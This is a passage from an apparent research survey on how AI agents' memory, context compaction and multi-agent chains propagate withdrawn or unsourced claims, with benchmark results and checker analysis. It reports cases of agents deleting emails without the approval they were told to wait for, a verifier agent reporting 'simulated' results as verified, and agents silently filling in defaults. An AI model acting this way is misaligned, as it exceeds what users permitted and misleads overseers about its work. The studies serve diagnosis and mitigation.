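### What an agent does with a stored claim

An upgraded memory causes harm only if an agent relies on it. Zhan and colleagues therefore gave the seven models a memory and a request that left out a necessary detail, such as the user's home city. The agent could take the detail from memory, ask the user or refuse. It was supposed to act on the memory if the user had made the original claim, but not if somebody else had.

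| What the agent received | Acted when it should not have | Acted correctly when it should have |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| The claim without its source | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| The claim without its source, and a general warning that memory may be unreliable | 26.2% | 26.1% |
| The claim with its source in the sentence | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| The claim without its source, and an authority label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
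| The claim with its source, and an authority label | 2.7% | 53.9% |

Without the source, the agents received the same sentence in both cases and acted about equally often. The general warning made them more cautious about everything. Naming the source in the sentence helped only a little, which fits the finding in *Manufactured Confidence* that agents pay little attention to who made a claim.

Labels that marked a claim as coming from the user, the assistant or elsewhere worked much better than only naming the source. But the prompts with labels also explained what each label allowed the agent to do, and the prompts that only named a source did not, so some of the improvement may come from the explanation. An agent that reads "a third-party report says" may not know that it should check with the user first.

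The researchers also tested the whole process, from conversation to action. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the memories and later acted on them. Qwen3.7-Max identified the message each memory came from, and ordinary software turned the sender's role into a label stored with the memory. Gemini took the wrong action in 59 of 350 cases (16.9%) without labels and in none with them. The number of correct actions stayed low, at 139 of 350 without labels and 140 with them, partly because labels could not restore the many user claims that had never reached memory.

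The fall to zero is impressive, but the test suited the method, because the conversations clearly separated the user's messages from everything else and the label depended only on that distinction. In the outage example, the same author made both the 40 million and 14 million claims, so a label based on the speaker would treat them alike. An agent's memory also needs to record that the first claim no longer stands.

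### Entries that go out of date

Memory systems often keep an old statement after a newer one has made it wrong. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 scenarios in which a user says something and later mentions a change without spelling out what it affects. For example, a user says they cycle to work every day and later that they have broken a leg. In other scenarios, both statements concern the same fact, as when a user who lives in Seattle mentions setting up utilities for a new flat in Portland. Chao and colleagues placed these remarks in long histories of up to 150,000 tokens and asked three kinds of question about each scenario.

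The best existing model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 55.2% of questions correctly overall, and GPT-5.4 answered 15.7%. Newer models have since replaced both. The table compares Gemini with CUPMEM, a memory system that Chao and colleagues built. When new information arrives, CUPMEM checks which older entries it affects and marks them as current, out of date or uncertain.

| Question | Gemini: same fact changed | Gemini: related fact changed | CUPMEM: same fact changed | CUPMEM: related fact changed |
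|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks directly whether the old fact still holds | 92% | 69% | 91% | 89% |
| Assumes that the old fact still holds | 30% | 14% | 78% | 75% |
| Makes an ordinary request that depends on the current fact | 71% | 55% | 32% | 43% |

Gemini often recognised an outdated fact when asked about it directly, but went along with requests that assumed it was still true, such as one for a maintenance plan for a bike the user supposedly rides every day. Some of these failures are debatable, because a request that describes the user as a daily cyclist is the newest statement about the user, and an assistant could reasonably believe it. Failures on ordinary requests, such as one for a commuting plan, are harder to excuse.

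CUPMEM scored 68.0% overall using GPT-4o mini, an old model that scored only 8.7% by itself. That suggests updating old entries when new information arrives, before anyone asks a question, helps. But CUPMEM did worse than Gemini on ordinary requests, which are probably the most common kind in real use.

The paper also examines why LightMem, the best of the existing memory systems tested, scored only 17.8%. When new information arrived, LightMem's search found the relevant old entry in 60.5% of cases, but the system marked only 3.3% of those entries for updating. When an entry wasn't marked, both versions stayed in memory. For direct questions, its search retrieved the new information 77.5% of the time, but more than half of the answers in those cases were still wrong.

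*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) measures how often a search ranks an outdated version of a fact first. It uses 892 real facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team the cyclist Peter Sagan rode for. Murshed stored every version and asked for the current one. On the 468 facts in the main test, ordinary similarity search ranked an outdated version first 53.0% of the time. A question about Sagan's current team matches sentences about his old and new teams almost equally well, so the search has little basis for choosing between them.

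Sorting the top results by date put the current version first 92.5% of the time, but did not reliably improve the final answers. With sorted results, one model's accuracy rose from 61.1% to 67.7%, while another's fell from 55.8% to 32.9%. The old version was still among the results, and neither model could see the dates. When Murshed showed the dates, both models were right at least 94% of the time, with or without sorting. A developer who already stores dates can therefore make answers much more accurate by including them in what the model reads.

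Even a system that records status correctly may fail to use it. In a smaller test with 150 facts, Graphiti marked the old statement as no longer valid in 157 of 179 updates, but its default search did not use the marks. The current version came first in only 34.7% of searches. When Murshed made the search put valid statements first, the figure rose to 83.3%.

### Why an explicit correction is a different test

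These scores don't estimate how often a memory system mishandles a correction like the April note, because Chao and colleagues excluded any scenario in which the user openly negates or corrects the earlier statement. In their test, a model has to infer that a broken leg rules out cycling to work. The April note states outright that the 40 million figure is wrong, so models would probably do better with it.

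Murshed also leaves out retractions. The facts in *StaleBench* were true for a time and then changed, so the newest value is always the right one. Choosing the newest value would work for the outage, because the author replaced 40 million with 14 million. But if the author had withdrawn the figure without replacing it, 40 million would still be the newest figure in memory, and a system that looks for the latest value would return it.

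A correction is also useful only if the system can tell which entry it corrects. Murshed tested a method that overwrites an old statement when a new one contains the full name of its subject. The method put the current version first 97.2% of the time when every statement used the full name, but only 16.9% of the time when later statements used a short form, such as "Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard". A memory system could likewise store the April note's "We withdraw the figure in section 3 of our report" as a new entry and leave the 40 million figure unchanged.

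### Instructions that disappear during compaction

Wang and colleagues studied the loss of instructions that limit how an agent may carry out a task, such as "don't act until I tell you to." Like a correction or retraction, such an instruction may appear only once, yet it changes what the agent should do with everything else it has read.

In the first experiment, an agent running on the open model gpt-oss-120b was told to review an inbox and suggest emails to delete, but to wait for approval before deleting anything. After compaction, the user sent a message such as "continue". The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions, but afterwards it deleted emails in 30 of them. In 28 of those 30 sessions, the summary had lost the instruction to wait for approval.

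The instruction survived in 25 of the 100 summaries. The agent deleted emails in two of those sessions (8%), compared with 28 of the 75 sessions where the instruction was missing (37%). In one session, the summary turned a request for suggestions into a task of deleting promotional and spam emails. When the user repeated the instruction straight after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions.

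Wang and colleagues then built a larger test, ConPACT, which inserts 15 such instructions into long chats, tool-using sessions and research tasks. The summarisers preserved 17% of the instructions on average. GPT-5.4 mini preserved between 6.7% and 98%, depending on the type of session, while two methods that only cut text preserved almost none.

The chat results may exaggerate the problem. Wang and colleagues created each long chat by joining about 128 separate conversations, and a summariser might reasonably assume that an instruction from the first one had lapsed, although the standard wording did include "For the rest of this session". But joining conversations cannot explain the whole loss. The research tasks were single sessions, and gpt-oss-120b preserved only 8.4% of instructions when it summarised sessions it had produced itself. In a separate set of coding sessions with 126 instructions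 that people had written, no summariser kept more than 28.6%.

Three things improved the odds:

- **A shorter history.** In the tool-using sessions, retention reached about 90% when the history had 10,000 tokens, and fell as it grew towards 100,000. The summaries stayed about the same length, so a longer history meant much heavier compression.
- **A later position.** Most summarisers were more likely to keep an instruction near the end of the history, close to the request for a summary.
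- **Emphatic wording.** Adding "This is an important constraint" raised retention for one summariser from 9.1% to 22.0%.

Keeping instructions in a separate list worked far better. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message, extract any lasting instruction and add it to a list, and the software then attached this list to the summary. This preserved 90% to 95% of the instructions. In a test with two possible answers, compliance with the instruction rose from about 54%, which is close to chance, to between 93% and 96%.

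### Why some missing facts cause wrong answers and others do not

When compression drops a fact, a model may say that it lacks the information rather than give a wrong answer. Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 compress a list of 2,000 invented facts about how strongly various compounds bind to their targets, from about 111,000 characters to 3,000. They then asked it about 20 of the facts. The model answered eight correctly and said that it did not have the information for the other 12.

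This is encouraging, but the experiment is small and its numbers are odd. Only about 54 of the facts, or 3% of the list, would fit into 3,000 characters at their original length, so getting 40% right is surprising. In another test in the paper, the same model answered only 25% correctly when it had compressed the facts to half their length, and none when it had compressed them to a fifth. Zahn and Chana do not explain the difference. Even if the result is sound, zero errors in 20 answers is compatible with a true error rate of more than 10%.

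The same researchers found a less benign loss when they tested project decisions. They scattered 20 unusual choices through an 88-turn conversation, such as allowing seven retries instead of the usual three. After one round of compaction, 91% of these choices survived. After a second round, in which the model summarised the earlier summary along with newer work, 62% survived, and after a third, 46%. When a decision was missing, the model used a standard default without reporting the gap.

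One difference between the two tests is whether the task asks for the missing fact. A question about a compound's binding strength asks for it directly, so the model can notice that the number is missing. An agent writing code to retry a failed request has no particular reason to check whether somebody once chose an unusual limit. It can also fill the gap with an ordinary value, which isn't possible for an invented compound because no ordinary value exists.

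A partial memory can mislead an agent more than no memory at all. In AuthMem-Bench, agents with no memory never took the wrong action, but those that received the claim without its source took it half the time. Similarly, an agent that has lost both the 40 million figure and its withdrawal may say that it does not know what the outage cost, but one that has lost only the withdrawal has a complete and plausible answer and no reason to look further.

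Pressure to remember more can therefore make matters worse. When Zhan and colleagues forced models to store a claim, the models stored many previously omitted claims without their source, until the instructions also required the source. A developer who wants an agent to remember more figures should ask it to store each figure's status in the same entry.

Wang and colleagues' separate list could also be adapted for corrections. A small model would record each correction as it arrives, and software would attach the list to every new summary. They tested the method only on instructions, and their extractor reads only what the user writes. An extractor for corrections would also have to read documents and tool results, because the agent in the outage example learned of the withdrawal from a file.

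## How the error passes from a summary to the next agent

If a summary omits that a claim was corrected, retracted or only quoted, other agents may rely on the claim. They can use a withdrawn figure in calculations or repeat it in reports, and those reports may become sources for still more agents.

### A budget built on a withdrawn figure

Suppose the company in the outage example runs three agents in a chain. A reader agent summarises the March report and leaves out the April note. An analyst agent uses the summary to work out how much to reserve for outages next year. It assumes the next outage will cost 10% more than the last one, and it adds 6 million euros for staff training. A writer agent turns the result into a recommendation for the board.

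| Agent | What it passes on | Can a reader recover the 40 million? |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | "The outage cost the company 40 million euros." | Yes, it is in the sentence |
| Analyst | "Reserve for next year: 50 million euros (last outage plus 10%, plus 6 million for training)." | Yes, by calculation: (50 − 6) ÷ 1.1 = 40 |
| Writer | "We recommend a reserve of 50 million euros to cover the company's exposure to outages." | No |

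The same calculation with the correct figure gives 21.4 million (14 × 1.1 + 6). The error has grown only slightly, from 26 million to 28.6 million, but it is now much harder to find. A search of the March report and the April note for "50 million" finds nothing that supports or contradicts it. Someone who reads the April note learns that 40 million is wrong, but the recommendation doesn't show that the reserve depends on that figure.

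Most experiments on chains of agents use a false fact that the researchers planted or a mistake that a model made by itself. A withdrawn figure should be harder to catch than either of these, because its author once found it plausible and it appears in a real document. But if an agent finds the correction, the error should be easier to catch, because the agent doesn't have to work out the truth for itself.

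### Detection along the chain

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, tested a chain much like this one. A researcher agent took figures from company filings, an analyst calculated changes and ratios, a writer produced a short report, and a reviewer checked the report for internal consistency. Each agent received only the previous agent's text. Across 140 questions, Singh and Pawar altered 346 numbers in the first agent's output, usually by 15% to 40%. In their example, they change Boeing's costs from $63.1 billion to $71.2 billion. The analyst uses the false figure to calculate an 8.3% rise, the writer links the rise to supply-chain problems, and the reviewer approves the report.

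To find the false numbers at each stage, the researchers had GPT-4o search for suspicious claims without access to the filings, and they used a simple program to compare the numbers with the correct ones.

| Output checked | GPT-4o, without the source | Program, with the correct values | Found by at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
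| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

The largest drop comes at the analyst's step, where calculations start to replace the original numbers. Part of the decline may be harmless, though. The percentages cover all 346 numbers at every stage, and a writer limited to 500 words has to leave some out. In a later experiment with the same questions but a different model, about 39% of the false numbers were missing from the final report even without any checks. Singh and Pawar describe the 82 numbers that neither method found at the end as having survived undetected, but some of them may simply have disappeared. (A missing number can also live on inside a calculation, as the 40 million does in the budget.)

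Stronger models did better at the first stage, again without seeing the source. Qwen3.5-397B caught 87% of the false numbers, compared with 51% for Llama 3 70B. All the models were better at spotting altered percentages than altered dollar amounts, because a large change to a percentage often makes it absurd. The 40 million figure would probably be even harder to spot, since it looked right to the person who wrote the report.

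The later experiment compared running the program once at the end with running it at every handoff. Without any checks, 60.7% of the false numbers reached the final report. With one check at the end, 58.4% did, and with a check at every handoff, 16.2% did. The final check lowered the figure by only 2.3 points because, in this set-up, no agent came afterwards to correct the numbers it flagged. The small gain is therefore weak evidence against checking at the end, and a company that sent flagged reports back for revision would presumably do better. The falling detection rates are a better argument for checking early.

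The first check alone caught 75.4% of the false numbers, and all three together caught 76.9%. Singh and Pawar estimate how many errors get through by multiplying the shares that escape each check:

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 10.6%

The formula is too optimistic because it assumes that each check catches its usual share of the false numbers the earlier checks missed. All three checks missed 23.1% of the false numbers, so the later checks mostly flagged numbers that the first had already caught. The advice to put the first check straight after the first agent is still sound.

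Early checks had drawbacks. In 87 of the 266 cases where a check caught a false number, the next agent removed it without adding the correct one. The average rating of the reports fell from 4.44 out of 5 with the final check to 3.93 with checks at every handoff, although the model that rated them had no information about which numbers were true.

Whether the program catches a withdrawn figure depends on what it compares the numbers with. If it has only the March report, it will approve the 40 million at every handoff.

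### Evidence that the next agent has but does not use

One possible safeguard is to give the analyst the original documents along with the summary. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent with good evidence of its own can resist a wrong message. One agent drafted an answer. A second agent answered the same question using its own evidence, such as the relevant passages or a description of a database, with or without the draft. The researchers used five models as the second agent and five sets of questions.

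In 2,667 cases, the second agent could answer correctly by itself, but it got 297 of these (11.1%) wrong when given the draft. The worst rate was 32%, for Kimi K2.6 on database queries. These figures understate the danger of a wrong draft, because many of the drafts were right. On 100 questions where the draft was wrong, GPT-4o mini kept a correct answer on 37 and copied the error on 23 others that it could answer alone. The researchers also examined 82 cases in which an agent abandoned a correct answer, and in 77 of them it gave the same wrong answer as the draft.

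Several obvious remedies failed. Labelling the draft "unverified tool output" made no clear difference, and neither did telling the agent to prioritise its own evidence. Letting the agent answer before it saw the draft did not protect it either. Step-by-step reasoning helped some models and hurt others. In the reasoning the researchers examined, agents typically cited the correct evidence but still gave the draft's answer.

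Hiding every draft would not be a solution, because correct drafts were useful. When the draft was wrong, hiding it raised accuracy by about 2 to 11 percentage points, depending on the questions. When the draft was right, hiding it cost 21 to 25 points. A system that hides only suspicious drafts therefore needs a good detector, and how good depends on how often the drafts are wrong:

| | Database queries | Questions combining several passages |
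|---|---|---|
| Drafts that were wrong | 61% | 13% |
| Flagged drafts that must really be wrong for hiding them to pay off | 66% | 94% |
| Flagged drafts that really were wrong, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the detector | 92% | 35% |

The detector was easily reliable enough for the first set but far too unreliable for the second. The same trade-off would apply to a company whose summaries are usually right.

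Telling the second agent exactly where the draft had gone wrong helped most. A general warning helped less, and pointing to the wrong place did not help at all. So a line such as "the author withdrew the 40 million figure in April" should help more than a reminder that summaries may contain errors. An analyst that has the April note already has something close to this, because the note states that the earlier figure is wrong. The evidence that Gong and colleagues supplied supported a different answer but did not state that the draft was wrong, so their rates may be too high for explicit corrections. None of their five models is among the strongest now available.

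Agents also leave evidence unused during longer tasks. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), Wang, Wen and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude to read the full records of 95 failed multi-agent runs and trace each failure to the first mistake behind it. In the larger of their two collections, which had 88 runs, that mistake typically came 18% of the way through the run. The failure became visible a median of 5.5 steps later, though in one run it took 126 steps.

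In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the record contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed. In 41 of these, an agent had received the evidence but never mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. One agent whose job was to verify results noted that the distances for some gyms were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified. Agents or their tools flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response completely removed the mistake. Typically an agent changed its plan but kept the false belief it was based on, so the same problem returned in another form.

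The sample contains only failed runs, so it cannot show how often agents overlook such evidence in general. If an agent had noticed the contradiction and fixed the mistake, the run might well have succeeded and never entered the sample. The finding that no response removed the mistake therefore largely follows from how the researchers chose the runs. People have not checked Claude's annotations, although in 59% of the 88 runs the first mistake Claude marked was within one step of the one that human annotators had called decisive.

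The mistake most similar to losing a withdrawal is misreading or dropping an observation. Wang and colleagues found ten such mistakes, which took a median of 8.5 steps to surface, compared with five for invented facts. Ten cases are too few to rely on, but the longer delay makes sense, because a misreading comes from a real document, while another agent may question an invented fact that has no source.

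### When a model's article becomes a source

Companies often store reports where other agents can find them. The writer's recommendation could then turn up in a search months later, next to the documents it came from. Liu simulated this kind of reuse and scored each article on whether it contained a false claim in full, endorsed it and rejected it. A fourth score counts articles that contain the claim without rejecting it. Here is how the scores would apply to sentences about the outage:

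| Sentence | Contains the claim of 40 million | Endorses it | Rejects it | Contains it without rejecting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The outage cost 14 million euros." | No | No | No | No |
| "The outage cost 40 million euros." | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| "The outage cost 14 million euros, not 40 million." | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| "Some reports put the cost at 40 million euros and others at 14 million." | Yes | No | No | Yes |

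A test that measures only endorsement would treat the last sentence the same as the first, even though the last gives another writer the complete false claim. The scoring also separates repeating an error from reporting it, a distinction the LLM judge in Rodrigues's experiments may not have made.

Liu used 12 facts, each with a correct and a false account. For example, a NASA briefing about Mars took place in Washington, but the false account placed it in Houston. Four models wrote short articles over five rounds, with two writers per round. Each writer received 12 pieces of text. Six gave the false account, two gave the correct one and two provided background. From the third round, the remaining two were either the articles from the previous round or more outside material, three-quarters of which was false. The table shows the last round, with 96 articles in each condition.

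| The article | With outside material | With returned articles | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the full false claim | 85 | 92 | +7.29 (2.08 to 13.54) |
| Contains it without rejecting it | 70 | 74 | +4.17 (−4.17 to 11.46) |
| Endorses it | 22 | 14 | −8.33 (−22.92 to 6.25) |
| Rejects it | 15 | 18 | +3.12 (−3.12 to 10.42) |

When articles were returned, more of the new articles contained the false claim but fewer endorsed it. Only the interval for the increase excludes zero, so the fall in endorsement could be due to chance, although a second model that annotated the articles found the same pattern.

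Kimi K2.6 also accounted for six of the seven extra articles that contained the false claim, rising from 17 to 23 out of 24. The other three models already included the claim in nearly every article, so they had little room to get worse. Against the overall trend in endorsement, DeepSeek endorsed the false claim more often with returned articles (six times instead of three).

The results also differed from fact to fact. Houston appeared without a rejection in six of eight articles with outside material and in all eight with returned articles. For a false quotation attributed to the German politician Heiko Maas, the number of articles without a rejection fell from six to four.

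The experiment's design partly explains the high totals, because false accounts outnumbered correct ones by at least three to one and the writers weren't told which to believe. An article that said most posts placed the briefing in Houston accurately described its material. A writer that had the April note would have a clear reason to prefer 14 million, so these totals don't predict how often it would still repeat the 40 million figure. The experiment is more useful for showing that writers can stop endorsing a claim and still repeat it in full.

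Liu then tried removing the false details from earlier articles, for example by changing "place the event in Houston" to "place it in one location". The edits made little difference. Of 48 new articles, 35 contained the false claim without rejecting it when the original articles were the input, and 36 did when the edited ones were. When Liu repeated the test, the count was 36 in both conditions. Fewer than half of the earlier articles qualified for editing, which limited the possible effect, and the rest of the material still contained the false accounts. One model wrote that most posts placed the event in Houston even though the edit had removed the city from the earlier article.

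The edit worked better on a false quotation from a separate set of facts. One model repeated the quotation in both of its articles before the edit and in neither afterwards, and a second try gave the same result. Deleting the 40 million figure from old summaries could therefore help a company, but probably not much while agents can still find the March report by itself.

A correction that quotes the 40 million in order to reject it keeps the figure available, but one that leaves it out doesn't warn the finance director who has it in a spreadsheet. Liu suggests that an article written to debunk a claim may need to state it exactly, while a general summary can mention the disagreement in less detail.

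For the outage, the less detailed version might be "The outage cost 14 million euros, much less than first reported." The finance director learns that an older figure exists, but a new reader doesn't see that figure. This works less well if the spreadsheet contains several old figures and the director needs to know which one to replace. The exact old figure is therefore most useful in a notice to people who already rely on it. How much risk it adds elsewhere is unknown, because Liu edited only articles that neither endorsed nor rejected the false claim, and so did not measure how often a later writer keeps a rejected claim but drops the rejection.

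### An agent that relies on its own earlier answers

A single agent can pass an error to itself, because its earlier replies become part of what it reads next. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) describes a conversation in which a user asked GPT-5.2 about "Cash for Clunkers", an American scheme to encourage people to replace old cars. The model couldn't open the user's link, so it wrote a general answer. When the user later linked to a paper by Mian and Sufi and asked for a summary, GPT-5.2 credited the paper to Busse, Knittel and Zettelmeyer, who had written a different one.

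When the researchers removed the model's earlier replies, it summarised the paper without naming any authors. They think the first answer had drawn on the paper by Busse and colleagues and the model later confused the two papers, but the wrong names could also have come from the model's training.

They also give a clearer example, in which Qwen3 listed *The Bell Jar* and *The Handmaid's Tale* among novels narrated by children, although both have adult narrators. When the user then asked for an abstract of a different text that mentioned neither book, the model's abstract included both.

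Huang and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 check 729 GPT-5.2 replies for harmful carryover. It flagged 104 (14.3%), including 27 that repeated a false fact. The most common problem was that GPT-5.2 stuck with an earlier task or assumption after the user had changed the request.

The researchers then took the 96 cases in the three largest categories, replaced the model's earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, and had it answer again. Claude found no carryover in any of the new replies. This result is not decisive, because Claude was searching for errors inherited from earlier replies, and random encyclopedia passages or pieces of code contain few errors to inherit. Claude would not have counted a new mistake of some other kind.

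Shortening the history may be a practical remedy. When the researchers replaced each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary, new answers were often as good as or better than those based on the full conversation. But a one-sentence summary that gives the cost of the outage as 40 million euros would still pass on the error, just as a longer reply would. An agent that needs the figure again should check the March report and the April note rather than its own summary of them.

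### When later agents repair the error

Some chains reduce errors. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) tested chains of two or three models, which answered questions in turn on ten topics, such as DNA and the Roman Empire. It gave each answer a hallucination score from 0 to 1, averaged over the answer's individual claims. In the three-agent chains, the score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last.

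The researchers also followed individual claims from one agent to the next:

| What happened to the claim | Share |
|---|---|
| The next agent corrected it | 35.2% |
| The error remained | 21.3% |
| The next agent weakened the error | 19.4% |
| The next agent deleted the claim | 11.4% |
| The next agent made the error worse | 7.3% |
| The next agent distorted or removed a true claim | 3.8% |
| The next agent changed its meaning in some other way | 1.6% |

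The agents corrected errors much more often than they made them worse. They also lost some true information, and average factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769.

The fall in the hallucination score probably exaggerates how much the later models repaired. The averages for each position in the chain match the averages for particular models to six decimal places, which implies that GPT-5.3 always went first and Llama 3 70B always went third. Some of the improvement may therefore be the difference between those two models. Better evidence comes from a separate test that varied the order, in which GPT-5.3 scored about 0.418 when it went first but 0.326 or 0.338 when it went last, so working from other models' answers does seem to have helped.

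These agents had two advantages over the analyst in the outage example. They received the original question and every earlier answer, and their topics were well covered in the models' training data. A model can use its training to detect a mistake about photosynthesis, but not a wrong figure for what an outage cost one company.

*Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) shows errors building up when five agents pass on a claim without a record of where it came from. The share of outputs that still meant the same as the original claim fell from 74.73% after the first agent to 62.67% after the fifth, while the share in which the claim had drifted or disappeared rose from 2.27% to 7.43%. The first agent changed about a quarter of the claims, roughly twice as many as the next four added in total. In this test, as in Singh and Pawar's, the first handoff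 is the most useful place for a check.

The analyst still has to work out which parts of the budget to change, even if the April note eventually reaches it. The 6 million euros for training does not depend on the cost of the last outage and should stay. Park and colleagues found that models often withdraw too much. In one logic problem, several overlooked a fact and a rule that still supported the conclusion. An analyst that had saved its formula with the result could avoid much of this difficulty by replacing 40 with 14 and recalculating the reserve.

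## Checking a summary against its source

The first handoff is the best place to catch a status error, because a checker can still compare the summary with its source documents. Most automatic checks split the summary into sentences or single claims, compare each one with passages from the source, and score how well a passage supports it. A withdrawn claim can pass these checks because the source still contains it.

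### Sentence-by-sentence scoring

An early method by Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, makes the problem easy to see. It uses a natural language inference (NLI) model, which reads two sentences and estimates the probability that the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The method pairs every source sentence with every summary sentence, keeps the highest probability of implication for each summary sentence, and averages these values:

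score = (1/N) × Σ<sub>j</sub> max<sub>i</sub> E<sub>ij</sub>

N is the number of sentences in the summary, and E<sub>ij</sub> is the probability that source sentence i implies summary sentence j. In the paper's example, the best matches for three summary sentences are 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, so the summary scores 0.67. Nothing in the source supports the sentence that scored 0.04, so its low score is correct.

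The next table applies the formula to two one-sentence summaries of the outage. The probabilities are invented.

| Source sentence | "The outage cost 40 million euros." | "The outage cost 14 million euros." |
|---|---|---|
| March: The outage cost the company 40 million euros in lost sales and repairs. | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| April: We withdraw the figure in section 3 of our report. | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| April: It included 26 million euros already booked against an earlier outage. | 0.02 | 0.02 |
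| April: The correct figure is 14 million euros. | 0.01 | 0.45 |
| **Score (highest value)** | **0.98** | **0.45** |

The summary with the withdrawn figure gets a nearly perfect score, and the correct summary gets less than half that. The March report states the 40 million outright, while the last sentence of the April note doesn't mention what the 14 million is for.

A clearer April note would raise the correct summary's score, but no wording could lower the 0.98. The formula uses only the best match, so adding a sentence to the source can never lower a score.

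Laban and colleagues also trained a version that uses all the probabilities for a summary sentence, not just the highest. On six collections of news summaries that people had checked for errors, it reached a balanced accuracy of 74.4%, compared with 72.1% for the simple formula. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of good summaries that pass and the share of bad ones that fail, so guessing scores 50%.) The trained version has much the same weakness as the simple formula. It treats a source sentence that contradicts the summary the same as one about something else, because both have a low probability of implying the summary.

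An obvious remedy is to also include the probability of contradiction. When Laban and colleagues tried this, accuracy changed by between −0.4 and +1.0 percentage points, depending on the NLI model. This is only weak evidence against the idea, because news articles probably rarely contradict themselves. In the outage example, the remedy would help only if the NLI model treated the 14 million and the 40 million as figures for the same thing.

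The method also consistently scored summaries made of copied sentences above rewritten ones in *Where did you get that?* (B, Conroy and colleagues, 2025). This gives a summariser that copies the March sentence an advantage over one that combines both documents to write "14 million euros, not the 40 million first reported".

### What newer checkers look for

An LLM judge can read both documents at once, so it has the information to connect the withdrawal with the figure. But the prompts for such judges often cover only support. Under the prompt in *Averaging Bias* (2026), the judge should accept a summary sentence only if the source directly supports every claim in it, and should reject a sentence that contradicts the source. "The outage cost 40 million euros" qualifies for acceptance because the March report supports it, and for rejection because the April note contradicts it. The prompt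 has no rule for this conflict beyond a general instruction to reject a sentence when in doubt.

With the prompt in *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025), a judge scores how well the input supports the summary, from 1 to 5. A judge could reasonably give the 40 million figure a high score. Neither prompt includes an instruction to check who made a claim or whether they still stand by it.

Judges also make mistakes on ordinary errors. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a benchmark of summaries and other answers based on long documents, and it compares possible judges on 320 answers with known labels. The published scores imply that GPT-5 caught 46 of the 68 answers that strayed from their document, but wrongly rejected 69 of the 252 good ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly rejected only 42 but caught only 33 of the 68. Newer models may do better. These figures cover errors of all kinds, so they don't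 show how a judge would treat a withdrawn claim.

A developer who uses a checker to choose between drafts may mostly just raise the checker's score. Zou and colleagues used a fast editing model to produce several repaired versions of each outdated summary and kept the one with the highest AlignScore. The average AlignScore rose from 0.64 to 0.78, but two measures of similarity to a reference summary barely changed. If the checker gives high scores to summaries that repeat withdrawn claims, choosing drafts this way will not remove those claims.

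*Relevant Is Not Warranted* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents ForceBench, the closest test of quoted claims. Each of its 198 pairs consists of a cautious claim that a passage supports and a slightly stronger claim that the same passage does not. For example, one passage says men may have been more susceptible to a historical plague, and the stronger claim says they were. In some pairs, the stronger claim turns a prediction or a dated statement into a present fact, much as a summary does when it shortens "a consultancy forecasts" to "will".

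Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 Flash judged all the pairs. When asked an ordinary question about whether the evidence supported the claim, they failed to score the cautious claim higher in 374 of 792 comparisons (47.2%). When asked whether the claim was stronger than the evidence allowed, they failed in 194 (24.5%). A prompt with irrelevant criteria did not help, so the improvement seems to come from the question, not just from longer instructions. Ties count as failures, which is fair if the judge accepted both claims but harsh if it rejected both out of caution.

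A simple program that looked for signs such as "may" becoming "will" failed on 23.2% of pairs. Its rules target the same kinds of overstatement as the test, so it would probably do worse elsewhere. Still, a similar program could flag a summary that drops the word "forecasts", with little computation. ForceBench does not cover withdrawn claims, and it deliberately leaves out the authority of the source.

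### When a speaker's words become fact

In *DIAL-SUMMER* (February 2026), Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues measured how often summaries present a speaker's statement as fact. Trained annotators marked errors in 192 summaries that Llama 3.3 70B wrote of conversations between a person and an AI assistant. Four other models then checked for the same errors, and the table gives their balanced accuracy for whole summaries.

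| Error | What the summary does | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viewpoint distortion | States what a speaker said as fact | 78% | 57% | 52% | 57% |
| Speaker misattribution | Credits the wrong speaker | 71% | 73% | 70% | 59% |
| Speaker identity bias | Assumes a speaker's gender, for example | Did not occur | Did not occur | Did not occur | Did not occur |
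| Wrong turn sequence | Changes the order of the conversation | 78% | 73% | 73% | 54% |
| Missed turn | Leaves out a whole turn | 83% | 60% | 64% | 55% |
| Wrong linking | Joins details that do not belong together | 69% | 54% | 53% | 58% |
| Changed meaning | Alters what a speaker meant | 55% | 52% | 52% | 48% |
| Extrinsic conversation | Adds something nobody said | 63% | 65% | 62% | 50% |
| Extrinsic context | Adds an outside explanation | 73% | 73% | 64% | 64% |
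| Missed conversation | Leaves out any detail at all | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

Viewpoint distortion occurred in 40 of the 192 summaries (20.8%). In one example, an assistant says that it is looking up a recipe, and the summary reports that it "began looking up a recipe", although the summariser's only evidence was the assistant's statement. The error tended to occur near the start of a summary, often because the person had explained why they were asking and the summary repeated the explanation as fact.

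Some people would not count all 40 of these as errors. Ramnath and colleagues describe the category as subjective and consider it acceptable when little is at stake, but not in a conversation between a bank and its client. They also classify it separately from hallucinations, so a company that tracks only its hallucination rate would miss it.

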